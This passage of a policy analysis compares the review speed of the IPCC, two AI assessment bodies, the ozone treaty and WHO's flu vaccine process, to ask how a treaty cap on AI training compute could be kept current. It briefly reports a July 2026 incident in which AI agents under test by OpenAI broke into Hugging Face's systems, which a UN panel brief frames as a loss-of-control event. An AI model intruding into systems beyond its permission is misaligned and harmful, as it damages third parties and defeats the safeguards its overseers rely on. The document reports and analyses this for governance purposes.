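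Some scientists were reluctant to study 1.5°C. Provost reports that many considered it unethical to present 1.5°C as a plausible outcome, and that others found the topic scientifically uninteresting. A scholar quoted in *Introducing 1.5*, from the Oslo climate research institute CICERO, called this reluctance the report's greatest difficulty, ahead of the tight deadline and the political scrutiny. *Taking science by surprise* (Livingston and Rummukainen, 2020) argues that political negotiation gave the 1.5°C target much of its scientific meaning. If governments can direct research towards a number they have chosen, a fast review may mostly produce evidence about that number. Reviewers of a compute cap would need to avoid this, because they should also look for new methods that nobody had thought to ask about.

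Another disadvantage of the political deadline was that the IPCC published the report only two months before the 2018 climate conference in Katowice, Poland. There, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report, and after several days of argument the conference welcomed only its "timely completion". Provost concludes that a report published just before a negotiation rarely helps, because countries have already settled their positions.

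Provost's one exception is a special report on land use from 2000. Negotiators postponed a decision on the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, until they could read the report, and they still took another year to agree. Publishing well before a decision on a compute threshold would give governments time to absorb the findings, but the evidence would be older when they decided.

### Two years is fast for a special report

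The special reports on land, on oceans and ice, and on cities have all taken longer. The Panel also decided on all three in April 2016, but left the one on cities for the seventh cycle.

| Special report | Outline agreed | Summary approved | Months from outline to approval | Months from the Panel's decision to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | October 2016 | October 2018 | 24 | 30 |
| Land | March 2017 | August 2019 | 29 | 40 |
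| Oceans and ice | March 2017 | September 2019 | 30 | 41 |
| Cities | Summer 2024 | Due in 2027 | About 30 or more | More than ten years |

The last figure for cities is misleading because the Panel deliberately delayed that report. The other three take about two and a half years from the outline, so two years is closer to the IPCC's fastest recent pace than to its normal one.

The slower reports weren't necessarily less rushed, because the IPCC prepared the two 2019 reports alongside the main assessment. According to the University of Edinburgh, the land report had 107 experts from 52 countries and was the first IPCC report with more authors from developing countries than from developed ones. The longer schedule probably doesn't explain that majority, because the IPCC picks authors near the beginning of the process.

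An earlier IPCC report, on renewable energy, was badly timed. Germany suggested it in 2005, but the IPCC had no resources to spare until it finished the fourth assessment in 2007. Experts held the scoping meeting in 2008, and the report came out in 2011. Provost writes that it might have been groundbreaking in the mid-2000s. Six years after the suggestion, other researchers had covered the subject, and the report added relatively little.

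## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel on AI

Two newer bodies assess AI for governments around the world, and both work faster than the IPCC did on its 1.5°C report. The International AI Safety Report began in 2023 and has published two full editions about a year apart. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published a report that July. Independent experts have the final say over the text of both bodies' reports, and governments don't approve it line by line.

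### From the Bletchley summit to a yearly report

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government commissioned it, and its secretariat is in the UK AI Security Institute, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired every edition.

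| Edition | Published | Time since the previous step | Summit it preceded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 6½ months after Bletchley | Seoul, May 2024 |
| First full report | January 2025 | 8½ months | Paris, February 2025 |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | 8½ months | – |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | 6 weeks | – |
| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | 10 weeks | India, February 2026 |

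The summits gave the writers fixed deadlines, so nobody had to negotiate a schedule the way governments have for the IPCC's seventh assessment. But those deadlines left governments less than two weeks to read each full report before the summit.

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report took about a year. Planning ran from February to July 2025, which left roughly seven months for writing, review and production. The team also published both Key Updates during those seven months. The IPCC's minimum comment periods alone add up to 22 weeks, or about five months.

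The second edition also covers less than the first. Bengio and colleagues limited it to risks from the most capable systems and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly because the UN panel would deal with broader concerns.

### Who writes and who reviews

Bengio leads a writing team of just over 30 people and is ultimately responsible for the text. Governments nominate advisers to the report, but the writers work independently of them. The report therefore avoids a government nomination round like the IPCC's. Recruiting authors for the IPCC's 1.5°C report and waiting for them to meet took 18 weeks. Skipping that round also makes the group of writers narrower. Nearly all of those on the 2026 edition who list an institution work in Europe or North America, whereas the IPCC normally wants at least two authors from developing countries in each group.

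Outside specialists review early drafts. A combined draft then goes to the government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society. For the 2026 edition, 18 companies sent reviewers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose products the report assesses. Several of the civil society reviewers, such as SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also employ members of the writing team. This overlap may be hard to avoid in a small field, but it makes the review less independent than it appears from the long list of reviewers.

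The writers consider the comments and use them "where appropriate", whereas the IPCC requires its authors to answer comments in writing.

The government nominees form an Expert Advisory Panel, which gave "technical feedback only" on the 2026 edition. The listed nominees come from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. China is on the list but the United States isn't, although a compute treaty would need both. The report's press releases describe these governments and organisations as backing it. But a disclaimer in the 2026 edition says that the report doesn't necessarily represent their views, so a government can back it without having agreed to any of its text.

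### Two months from the newest evidence to publication

The 2026 edition uses evidence published before December 2025 and came out on 3 February 2026, just over two months after that cutoff (International AI Safety Report, 2026). The writers finished the first full edition on 5 December 2024, about eight weeks before its publication. For the IPCC's 1.5°C report, nearly five months passed between the deadline for journal acceptance and the approval of the summary.

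Even the eight weeks between the end of writing and publication were long enough for the main text to miss something important. In December 2024, OpenAI released test results for o3, one of the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. It did much better than earlier models on difficult problems in programming and science, and Bengio had to cover it in a separate note at the front of the January report.

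By October 2025, millions of people were using such models every day. In the Transformer article *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the report's leaders give this as an example of why they added the Key Updates, which are shorter reports on a few developments. The first covers new capabilities and what they mean for risk, and the second covers risk management and technical safeguards (International AI Safety Report, 2025). Like the full reports, the updates contain no policy recommendations (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *First key update*, 2025).

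Suppose governments replaced a compute threshold once a year, using a report with a two-month lag. By its last day, each threshold would rest on evidence 14 months old. At a halving time of eight months, efficiency would improve 3.4-fold over those 14 months, compared with 21-fold for a review every two years with the 1.5°C report's 11-month lag. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would improve about 15-fold in 14 months, so a cap with a tenfold margin would need replacing after ten months instead of twelve.

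These figures leave out the time governments would need to adopt the new number. If adoption took six months, roughly the shortest time under the EU's procedure, the drift at a halving time of eight months would reach 5.7-fold. At that pace, a yearly report would still be fast enough for a cap with a tenfold margin, but not for one with a fourfold margin.

### A standing panel at the United Nations

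Governments decided to create the UN panel in September 2024 as part of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. They took another 11 months to settle its terms. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325, gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN.

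The panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and may add thematic briefs. It covers only non-military AI. Its members present the yearly report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and other groups that lasts up to two days. Because the resolution requires a report every year, the panel doesn't have to agree a new timetable with governments for each one.

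More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI during an open call in autumn 2025, according to the panel's *FAQ*. The UN Secretary-General picked 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The United States and China each have two members. At their first meeting on 3 March, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

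### A report written in six weeks

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after that meeting. According to a United Nations transcript, Ressa said at the launch that the members had written it in about a month and a half and that its figures ran through May, which "already feels like a while ago". The reference list includes a data page dated 28 May, less than five weeks before publication, and many preprints, which researchers post before a journal has reviewed them. Citing preprints avoids the wait for journal publication that made the evidence in the 1.5°C report so old.

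The first report, however, came 21 months after the decision to create the panel. Negotiating terms and choosing members took up nearly all of that time. A treaty that relied on a scientific body to revise a compute threshold would need to set that body up well before the first revision was due.

The report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) shows some signs of haste. Its reference list contains several works twice and one OECD study three times. More importantly, the report describes itself as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", so that consultation will follow publication. Governments had five days to read the report before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. The panel's website offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages, but the full text only in English and French.

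Some of the evidence was also older than the cut-off suggests. Bengio said at the launch that studies of AI's effect on jobs tend to take a year or two, and that the technology changes in the meantime. Even a panel that shortens its own procedure has to wait for research to be finished.

The panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026 as an "advance unedited version". The brief assesses an incident from about two months earlier, in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the agents had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let them.

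In February, Bengio and colleagues had written that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control. The two statements don't directly contradict each other, because the February report used "loss of control" to mean a situation with no clear way of regaining control, and people did stop the July incident. But Bengio led both bodies, and within eight months the question had changed from whether systems had the capabilities to why safeguards had failed. An annual report would have left governments with the February assessment until early 2027.

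By early December 2026, the panel's main publications were the preliminary report and this brief. Its next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

### Disputes over rigour and independence

Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, compares the panel with the IPCC in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He notes that the IPCC's long cycles allow extensive review of drafts, and that the UN panel's thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The September brief, which is the panel's fastest product, therefore also has the weakest checks.

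Oweke also criticises the resolution for not explaining how the panel should set its own rules of procedure. A plenary of member governments sets the IPCC's rules, including those on conflicts of interest and preparing reports. Governments couldn't agree on detailed principles for the UN panel, so they adopted a vague text. This probably helped the panel start quickly, and it leaves no plenary in which a few governments could hold up a report. But governments also haven't agreed in advance on what counts as an adequate review, so they could more easily dismiss the procedure behind a finding they disliked.

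Oweke is also concerned that four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology companies. The panel requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they apply and throughout their terms. Members also promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. These rules help, but a member can follow them and still hesitate to criticise an employer. The risk would be greater if the panel advised on a compute cap, which could stop that employer from training its next model.

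The United States had different objections to the panel. A US representative said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and called the selection of members "nontransparent", the Inquirer reported. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the members had come through an independent review by three UN bodies. That doesn't explain why the reviewers chose these 40 people over the other applicants.

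Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the preliminary report's definition of AI, which describes machines that "perceive, learn and act" and doesn't mention the people who build them. He argues that the panel took a political position while trying to be neutral, and that governments will copy the definition into their policies. Bengio had said at the launch that AI "is developed by humans under societal rules and incentives", so he seems to agree with the underlying point. Longer outside review might have caught the problem. Careless definitions could do more damage in a rule on compute, for example by leaving it unclear whether computation used to generate training data counts towards the limit.

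The two bodies also overlap. Besides Bengio, at least two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, advised on the 2026 safety report, and the panel cites that report in its own report. Governments shouldn't count agreement between the two as two independent confirmations.

A panel that is independent of governments still faces pressure to compromise. Ressa said that 40 scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A panel that set a compute threshold by consensus might choose a number too high to prevent the models it was worried about, because members who expected slower progress would also have to accept it.

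### Advice that binds nobody

At the launch, an AFP journalist asked whether the panel would have any effect without making recommendations, since the IPCC had described climate science for decades without getting governments to do enough. Bengio replied that policy advice would politicise the panel's work and make it harder to present the evidence. He said people familiar with the "political wrangling" over IPCC summaries had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart. Ressa had said earlier that the report was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it didn't prescribe policy.

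Both co-chairs said that policy was a matter for the Global Dialogue, where governments take part. But the panel's FAQ describes the Dialogue as neither a regulatory nor an enforcement body. Each meeting's co-chairs produce a summary. Nobody in this arrangement has the power to turn the panel's findings into a limit on training.

Governments have therefore given up fairly little by letting experts publish quickly and without their approval, because nothing in the text obliged them to act. Even so, according to Oweke, the developing countries' bloc wanted more say over nominations and some government guidance of the panel, which richer countries opposed. If the panel's yearly report automatically changed a compute cap, governments would have much stronger reasons to demand control over who wrote it and what it contained. Some might still accept a quick review under those conditions, but neither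 body has tested this.

To revise a cap, reviewers would need to know how little computation is now enough for a dangerous capability, and neither body has had to produce that kind of evidence. The resolution limits the UN panel to "synthesizing and analysing existing research", and the safety report is also a synthesis. Ressa said that only developers can see how their systems behave in real use, and that everyone else gets "what they choose to share". The technical body in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would receive training code and test models itself, so it could learn things that a panel reviewing existing research can't.

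The UN arrangement faces a modest political test in 2027. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue will consult governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. In the General Assembly session that begins that September, governments will review the Global Digital Compact and may decide whether the panel's terms should continue. The panel can issue reports without their approval, but may need it to keep working in its present form.

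## Two faster international procedures: ozone limits and influenza vaccines

Neither AI panel can change a limit on training. Two older procedures come closer to what a compute treaty would need, because both regularly turn expert reviews into technical decisions. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty that protects the ozone layer, lets governments tighten limits on chemicals without ratifying a new agreement each time. Twice a year, the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends which influenza viruses a vaccine should protect against.

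### How governments change an ozone limit

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer in September 1987, mainly to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The treaty limits each country's annual production and consumption of CFCs to a percentage of its 1986 level.

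Article 6 requires the parties to reassess these limits at least every four years, starting in 1990. They convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment, and the panels have a year to report. Today there are three panels, on atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The technology panel also reports every year, so governments hear about new substitutes between full assessments.

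Under Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol, the parties can act on an assessment by "adjusting" the limits on chemicals the treaty already lists. The secretariat circulates each proposal at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. The parties must first seek consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority of those voting can adopt the change. The new limit takes effect six months after the UN notifies the parties, unless the decision gives another date. It is "binding on all Parties", according to the rule quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, and no parliament has to ratify it. A government that voted against the change would have to comply or leave the treaty, which takes a year's notice.

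The majority originally had to represent at least half of all consumption of the chemicals, so a few large consumers could have blocked a change. Under an amendment agreed in London in 1990, a change now needs separate majorities of developing countries and of all other parties instead, according to the text published by UNEP, the UN Environment Programme. If a compute treaty used the original rule and counted computing power instead of chemicals, the United States could probably block any change on its own, since most of the world's AI chips are there.

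The parties appear never to have used the vote. They have adopted every adjustment by consensus, including the complete phase-out of CFCs. The voting rule may still have helped, because governments have more reason to compromise when they know others can outvote them, but nobody can measure that effect.

Adding a chemical to the treaty is slower, because it requires an amendment that binds only the countries that ratify it. The meetings of 1990 and 1992 adopted both adjustments and amendments, according to the United Nations' *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone*. The 1990 adjustments took effect after eight months, while that year's amendment took more than two years. A compute treaty with the same rules could lower a cap of 10^24 FLOP fairly quickly, but it would need an amendment to cover something new, such as the computation a model uses to answer questions.

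### Three sets of CFC limits in five years

The table shows the CFC limits for industrialised countries. Developing countries with low consumption had ten more years to comply.

| Decision | Adopted | In force | Yearly limit, as a share of the 1986 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original treaty, Montreal | September 1987 | January 1989 | 100% from mid-1989, 80% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 |
| London adjustments | June 1990 | March 1991 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 |
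| Copenhagen adjustments | November 1992 | September 1993 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |

In 1987, governments agreed only to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. Five years later, they agreed to end it by 1996, except for a few essential uses such as asthma inhalers.

The original treaty's last cut, to a 50% limit, would take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. A deadlock would therefore have left the stricter limit in place, as it would with a compute cap that falls on a schedule.

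The London adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, just over eight months after the parties adopted them, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The six-month period starts only when the UN sends its notice, which accounts for the other two months. Changes adopted in December 1995 also took eight months, according to the notice in the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1996). One of them replaced "Three point one" with "Two point eight" in the limit on a group of CFC substitutes, according to UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. Governments could change the number in a compute treaty just as simply.

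The London limits, however, took 14 months to become binding, counting from the deadline for proposals. Suppose a compute treaty followed that timetable, with evidence that was completely up to date when the proposal went out, and the parties lowered the cap at every yearly meeting. Each cap would then rest on evidence 26 months old by its last day. At a halving time of eight months, efficiency would have improved about 9.5-fold, just within a tenfold margin. The CFC limits changed less often, with the Copenhagen limits replacing the London ones after 30 months. At that interval, the evidence would be 44 months old by a cap's last day, and efficiency would have improved about 45-fold.

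The new limits also gave industry several years to adapt. The parties agreed in mid-1990 to a 50% limit starting in 1995, and in late 1992 to a phase-out three years later. A compute cap could hardly allow that much time, because better algorithms would make the new number obsolete before it took effect.

### Why the ozone limits could wait

A tonne of CFCs does about as much damage to the ozone layer in one year as in another, so a CFC limit doesn't become less effective over time the way a compute cap does. Governments tightened the limits because researchers measured larger ozone losses than they had expected and companies developed replacements. The main CFCs stay in the atmosphere for roughly 50 to 100 years, so a year's delay in tightening the limits added to a large existing stock. This was harmful but didn't defeat the purpose of the treaty. A similar delay in lowering a compute cap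 could allow someone to train the kind of model the cap was meant to prevent.

Replacements for CFCs weren't readily available in 1987, and industry expected them to be expensive. Within a few years, chemical companies had alternatives for most uses, and those that sold them could profit from an earlier ban. This made consensus easier, as did a fund that richer countries agreed to at the London meeting to help developing countries pay for the change.

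The closest substitute for training computation is a better algorithm, which lets a developer build the prohibited kind of model while staying under the cap. Better algorithms are therefore the reason the cap needs tightening, whereas substitutes for CFCs made the limits on those chemicals easier to tighten. Companies whose business depends on training more capable models would also gain much less from a strict limit than the makers of CFC replacements did.

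### How WHO chooses the viruses for a vaccine

Influenza viruses change constantly, so a vaccine based on an old virus may protect poorly against a new one. Since 1971, WHO has recommended which viruses to use in vaccines. Since 1998 it has done so twice a year, in February for the northern hemisphere's next season and in September for the southern hemisphere's.

A WHO draft, *A Description of the Process of Seasonal and H5N1 Influenza Vaccine Virus* (2007), gives the time each step takes.

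| Step | Who does it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the virus in a patient's sample and grow it | National influenza centres | Hours to 3 weeks |
| Grow it in eggs for use in vaccines | Some national centres, WHO's partner laboratories and a regulator's laboratory | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Infect ferrets and collect their antibodies | WHO's partner laboratories | 3 to 5 weeks |
| Test antibodies against many viruses and sequence some of the viruses | WHO's partner laboratories | 1 to 3 weeks |
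| Test blood from vaccinated people | Partner laboratories and national regulators' laboratories | 3 to 16 weeks |
| Review the results and choose viruses | The same laboratories | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Prepare the chosen viruses and test materials for manufacturing | Laboratories and vaccine makers | 16 to 17 weeks |

Going from a patient's sample to a recommendation therefore takes 9 to 33 weeks if the steps are done one after another. But laboratories do much of the testing all year, so most results are ready before the experts meet. As of 2007, the network tested 150,000 to 200,000 samples a year and studied about 5,000 viruses in detail. It now includes more than 150 laboratories in about 130 countries.

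The antibody tests give the experts a common way to compare viruses. Each test measures how far ferret blood serum can be diluted before it stops blocking a virus. In the results behind the February 2026 recommendation, serum from ferrets infected with the previous season's H3N2 vaccine virus still blocked that virus at a dilution of 1 in 320. It didn't block five of six samples of a newer variant, subclade K, even at 1 in 40. Reviewers of a compute threshold have no equally accepted test of how much efficiency has changed.

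The meetings are short. *Recommendations announced for influenza vaccine composition* (WHO, 2025) reports that WHO reached its February 2025 recommendation in four days. Participants attend by invitation, and WHO (2026) lists those at the September 2025 meeting as laboratories, networks that track animal influenza, and other specialists. Many of the laboratories belong to governments, but no assembly of delegates has to approve the recommendation.

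WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026) came out on 27 February and used surveillance data up to 8 February, only 19 days earlier. The experts could use results straight from the laboratories, and they received some early estimates of vaccine effectiveness in confidence. Unlike the people who wrote the IPCC's 1.5°C report, they didn't have to wait for journals.

If reviewers set a compute cap on the same schedule, using 19-day-old data and issuing a new number every six months with immediate effect, efficiency would improve about 1.8-fold before each replacement, assuming the compute needed for a given result halved every eight months. Even if algorithms improved 60-fold a year, the gain would be just under tenfold. This is the only existing government review procedure considered here that could keep up with the fastest estimate, and only if approving the number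 took no time.

Nine experts advised on the February 2026 recommendation, and four declared that their research units had received outside funding, including money from vaccine companies or their trade association. WHO disclosed these interests to everyone at the meeting and let all four take part. The conflict is less serious than it would be for a compute cap, because vaccine makers generally want a vaccine that works, while an AI company would have a direct interest in a higher cap.

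### When the virus changes after the decision

Making enough vaccine takes months, so WHO has to predict which viruses will spread and choose them up to eight months before people need the vaccine. The prediction failed badly in the 2014–15 season, as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) describes in its *Summary of the 2014-2015 Influenza Season*. WHO chose its H3N2 virus in mid-February 2014. Laboratories first detected a changed H3N2 virus in late March, when it was too rare for anyone to tell that it would spread. By the following winter, more than 80% of the H3N2 viruses that the CDC analysed differed from the one in the vaccine.

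The vaccine reduced H3N2 illness that season by only 13%, and influenza illness overall by 23%. *Enhanced genetic characterization of influenza A(H3N2) viruses and vaccine effectiveness* compared vaccination rates among patients who tested positive for H3N2 and patients without influenza. Effectiveness was 1% (95% confidence interval −14% to 14%) against the main changed group and 44% against a group that still resembled the vaccine virus. The difference suggests that the change in the virus caused most of the failure.

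Something similar happened in 2025, with a milder result. The CDC first identified subclade K in June, after WHO had chosen the viruses for the northern winter's vaccines, and the variant made up 93% of the H3N2 viruses that US laboratories later characterised. *Interim Estimates of 2025–26 Seasonal Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness* (Maloney, Reeves and colleagues) found that vaccination reduced outpatient visits for influenza by 22% to 34% in adults and 38% to 41% in children, which it described as lower than in recent seasons. In Europe, *Influenza vaccine effectiveness from nine studies during drifted A(H3N2) subclade K predominance* (Lucaccioni, Marques and colleagues, 2026) estimated effectiveness against influenza A at 25% to 45% across all ages, which it described as similar to other seasons.

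*Influenza activity and estimated vaccine effectiveness during the 2025-2026 influenza season* reports that antibodies in vaccinated people were only 1.6 times less effective against subclade K than against the vaccine virus, a smaller drop than the ferret tests had suggested. One likely reason is that most people, unlike laboratory ferrets, have already been exposed to many influenza viruses. A quick laboratory measure can therefore help rank viruses but still estimate their harm poorly. The same caution applies to AI benchmarks, which reviewers might use to decide how much computation is now dangerous.

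WHO took two meetings to respond fully to subclade K, a variant of H3N2 influenza. In September 2025, WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2025) still specified a related H3N2 virus for the southern hemisphere. Later tests showed that antibodies to that virus recognised many subclade K viruses well. WHO chose a subclade K virus in February 2026. Vaccines containing it were due in the northern hemisphere that autumn, more than a year after the CDC had identified the variant.

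Lowering a compute cap requires no manufacturing, so governments could in principle act on a late discovery within days. But they would have less room for error. A poorly matched vaccine usually gives some protection, and a better one can replace it the next year. If an outdated cap allowed someone to train a dangerous model, lowering the cap afterwards wouldn't remove the model.

WHO also gets evidence of its mistakes quickly, because several countries measure vaccine effectiveness every season. Reviewers of a compute cap could find out that they had set it too high only if developers disclosed which models they had trained or inspectors tested those models.

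### Which features a compute treaty could copy

A compute treaty could most easily copy the fixed calendar. WHO holds its influenza vaccine meetings every February and September, and the ozone treaty's parties meet every year, so governments don't negotiate the timing of each review. Standing groups of experts also save time. WHO works with the same laboratories from one meeting to the next, whereas the IPCC recruits authors for each report.

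Both procedures address narrow questions. In September 2026, WHO's experts chose three viruses for each type of vaccine, the same ones as in February (CIDRAP, *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern hemisphere flu shots*). The ozone parties usually change a few percentages and dates. A compute cap is only a single number, but choosing it means deciding which capabilities are too dangerous and how much risk to accept. Governments would have to settle those questions in the treaty itself, or they would reopen them at every review.

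A steady supply of data would be harder to copy. Countries share influenza samples voluntarily, mostly because each needs a good vaccine and none can track the virus alone. Cooperation can continue despite a political dispute. An expert from the CDC's influenza laboratory advised at the February 2026 meeting even though the United States had decided to leave WHO. But sharing depends on money and a fair return. Shipments of samples fell slightly before that meeting because of funding problems. In 2007 Indonesia withheld samples of H5N1 bird influenza because it expected companies elsewhere to turn them into vaccines it couldn't afford.

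AI developers gain much less from sharing. Details of an efficient training method are valuable to competitors and rival governments, and disclosing them could lead to a lower cap. A treaty would probably have to require developers to hand over the data and protect it from leaks, as the draft by Scher and colleagues tries to do.

WHO can leave the choice to a small group partly because its advice isn't binding, and national or regional authorities decide which viruses their vaccines contain. The European Medicines Agency's *EU recommendations for the seasonal influenza vaccine composition for the season 2026/2027* (2026), for example, came out a month after WHO's advice. Authorities generally follow that advice because they want the same thing from a vaccine and manufacturers benefit from a common choice. A compute cap that each government could adjust for itself wouldn't work, since developers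 could train in the country with the highest limit.

Limits under the ozone treaty are binding, but governments have to adopt them, which took 14 months in the London case. WHO's experts choose viruses for influenza vaccines in days, but nobody has to follow their advice. A body that set binding compute limits that quickly would have a power that governments have not given to the experts on ozone or influenza.

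## Which IPCC steps could be shortened, and at what cost

Governments might more easily accept a fast review of a compute cap if it kept the parts of the IPCC's procedure that they value. Some of those parts take far more time than others. The 1.5°C report took 100 weeks from the call for authors to the end of the approval session. Recruiting authors and writing drafts took 75 of those weeks, the three reviews took 24, and the approval session took one.

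### Scoping

The Panel agreed the outline for the 1.5°C report six months after it accepted the request, and the outlines for the main reports of the sixth cycle in month 23. A compute treaty could remove this step by fixing the question in advance. The question might be, for example, what is the least training computation now needed to produce a model with the capabilities listed in an annex.

The outline is meant to keep a report useful to governments and limited to what the research can support. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) is the best-known outside review of the IPCC's procedures. The UN and the IPCC commissioned it from a body of national science academies after critics found errors in the fourth assessment. Most of those the Council consulted supported scoping, but they complained that governments settle the outline so early that authors struggle to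 include new findings. The Council suggested letting scientists adjust an outline without waiting for the next plenary session.

Governments also use the outline to limit what a report can cover. In *The Politics of Approval*, Hughes follows one dispute, over how to group countries by income and emissions, from the outline of the fifth assessment to the approval session. With a standing question, governments would not have to repeat such disputes, but they would probably fight harder over the original wording because it would govern every later review.

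The question could also become outdated. If it covered only training computation, reviewers would miss gains from letting models compute for longer when they answer. A treaty could let reviewers report on subjects outside the question, even if they couldn't change the cap on that basis.

### Author selection

A treaty body could save the 18 weeks that this step took for the 1.5°C report by appointing its experts to terms of several years, as the UN has done with its AI panel.

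The IPCC's nomination round only partly achieves its aim of bringing in a range of views and authors from every region. Scientists in developing countries told the InterAcademy Council that some national officials don't know who the best candidates are or choose nominees for political reasons. Hughes calculates that 14 countries supplied 60% of the people who drafted the working groups' summaries in the fifth and sixth assessments. The United States, Germany and the UK alone supplied 34%. Repeating the selection for every report hasn't corrected this, so a treaty body that chose its members once, with firm regional quotas, might do no worse.

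But members of a standing panel would have to judge their own earlier work. The Council warned that authors tend to give their own views too much weight, and some of the people it consulted said that chapters leave out views the lead authors reject. Experts who had based the last threshold on a halving time of eight months might be slow to accept evidence that it is five. Replacing a third of the members each year would reduce this risk. The panel could also ask outsiders for a separate estimate before showing them its own.

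### Drafting

The IPCC's rules set no minimum time for writing. Writing the three drafts of the 1.5°C report took 49 weeks, partly because there was so much to read. The number of relevant publications grew from about 5,000 in 1991–1995 to about 19,000 in 2001–2005, according to the Council.

Reviewers of a compute threshold could keep a single text up to date by rewriting only the parts that new evidence changes. They could also replace some of the reading with calculation. *Refining national greenhouse gas inventories* criticises the IPCC for still writing its guidelines for counting emissions as it did in 1996, by having experts read the studies and agree on a judgement, even though large datasets now allow a more structured synthesis that depends less on individual interpretation. Under a compute treaty, inspectors could enter every declared training run and test result in a database,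 and reviewers could rerun the same analysis whenever they needed a new number.

This would save months, but someone would still have to choose the analysis. Estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely, partly because researchers used different models, benchmarks and statistical methods. A government that wanted a high cap would have a reason to favour a method that gives a low estimate of progress. It would argue for that method when the parties chose one, instead of waiting to argue over the draft.

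If authors only amend a text, old mistakes can also survive because nobody rereads the parts that seem settled. The panel would need to check the whole text from time to time, perhaps every two or three years.

### The two expert reviews

Merging the expert review of the first draft with the expert and government review of the second draft would save a comment period and a round of revision. For the 1.5°C report, the first review and the revision that followed took 22 weeks.

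The IPCC's most famous mistake got through both reviews. The 2007 report on climate impacts stated that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. The claim came from a non-peer-reviewed 2005 publication by the conservation organisation WWF.

The InterAcademy Council reconstructed this from the reviewers' comments, which the IPCC publishes. None of the six experts who reviewed the section in the first draft criticised it. The second draft drew 12 expert comments, two of which concerned the claim. One reviewer noticed that the claim contradicted the next sentence, which said the glaciers would still cover 100,000 square kilometres in 2035. The authors noted that they had "missed to clarify this one". Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University cited research suggesting that some large glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing.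 The authors replied that they couldn't obtain the studies and would consider them for the final version.

The authors never changed the text, and the Review Editors, whose job was to make sure authors dealt with review comments, didn't insist. India's government also objected to a "very drastic conclusion" in the draft summary and asked the authors to cite a source or delete it. They reworded and shortened that part of the summary, but the claim stayed in the chapter.

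The glacier error became a scandal in early 2010, almost three years after governments had approved the report. Polls in the United States and the UK showed falling confidence in climate science around that time. The error was probably only part of the reason, because climate scientists' emails had been stolen and published shortly before, causing a separate controversy.

This case supports keeping a second review, since the first produced no warning. But longer reviews wouldn't have helped, because reviewers found the problem in the time they had and the authors failed to act. One combined review might catch as many errors as two if someone independent made the authors respond. The co-chairs responsible for a report also choose its Review Editors, which the Council considered a weakness. A treaty could give that choice to a separate office.

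The Council also proposed saving authors' time by having Review Editors list the most important issues. Authors would answer those in detail, other substantive comments briefly and editorial comments not at all. According to IPCC (2011), the Panel responded by raising the maximum number of Review Editors per chapter from two to four and welcoming new guidance for them. Authors still have to answer every comment, though, and the sixth assessment drew about twice as many as the fourth, which had about 90,000. Under the Council's proposal, reviewers would lose only the written replies to minor points.

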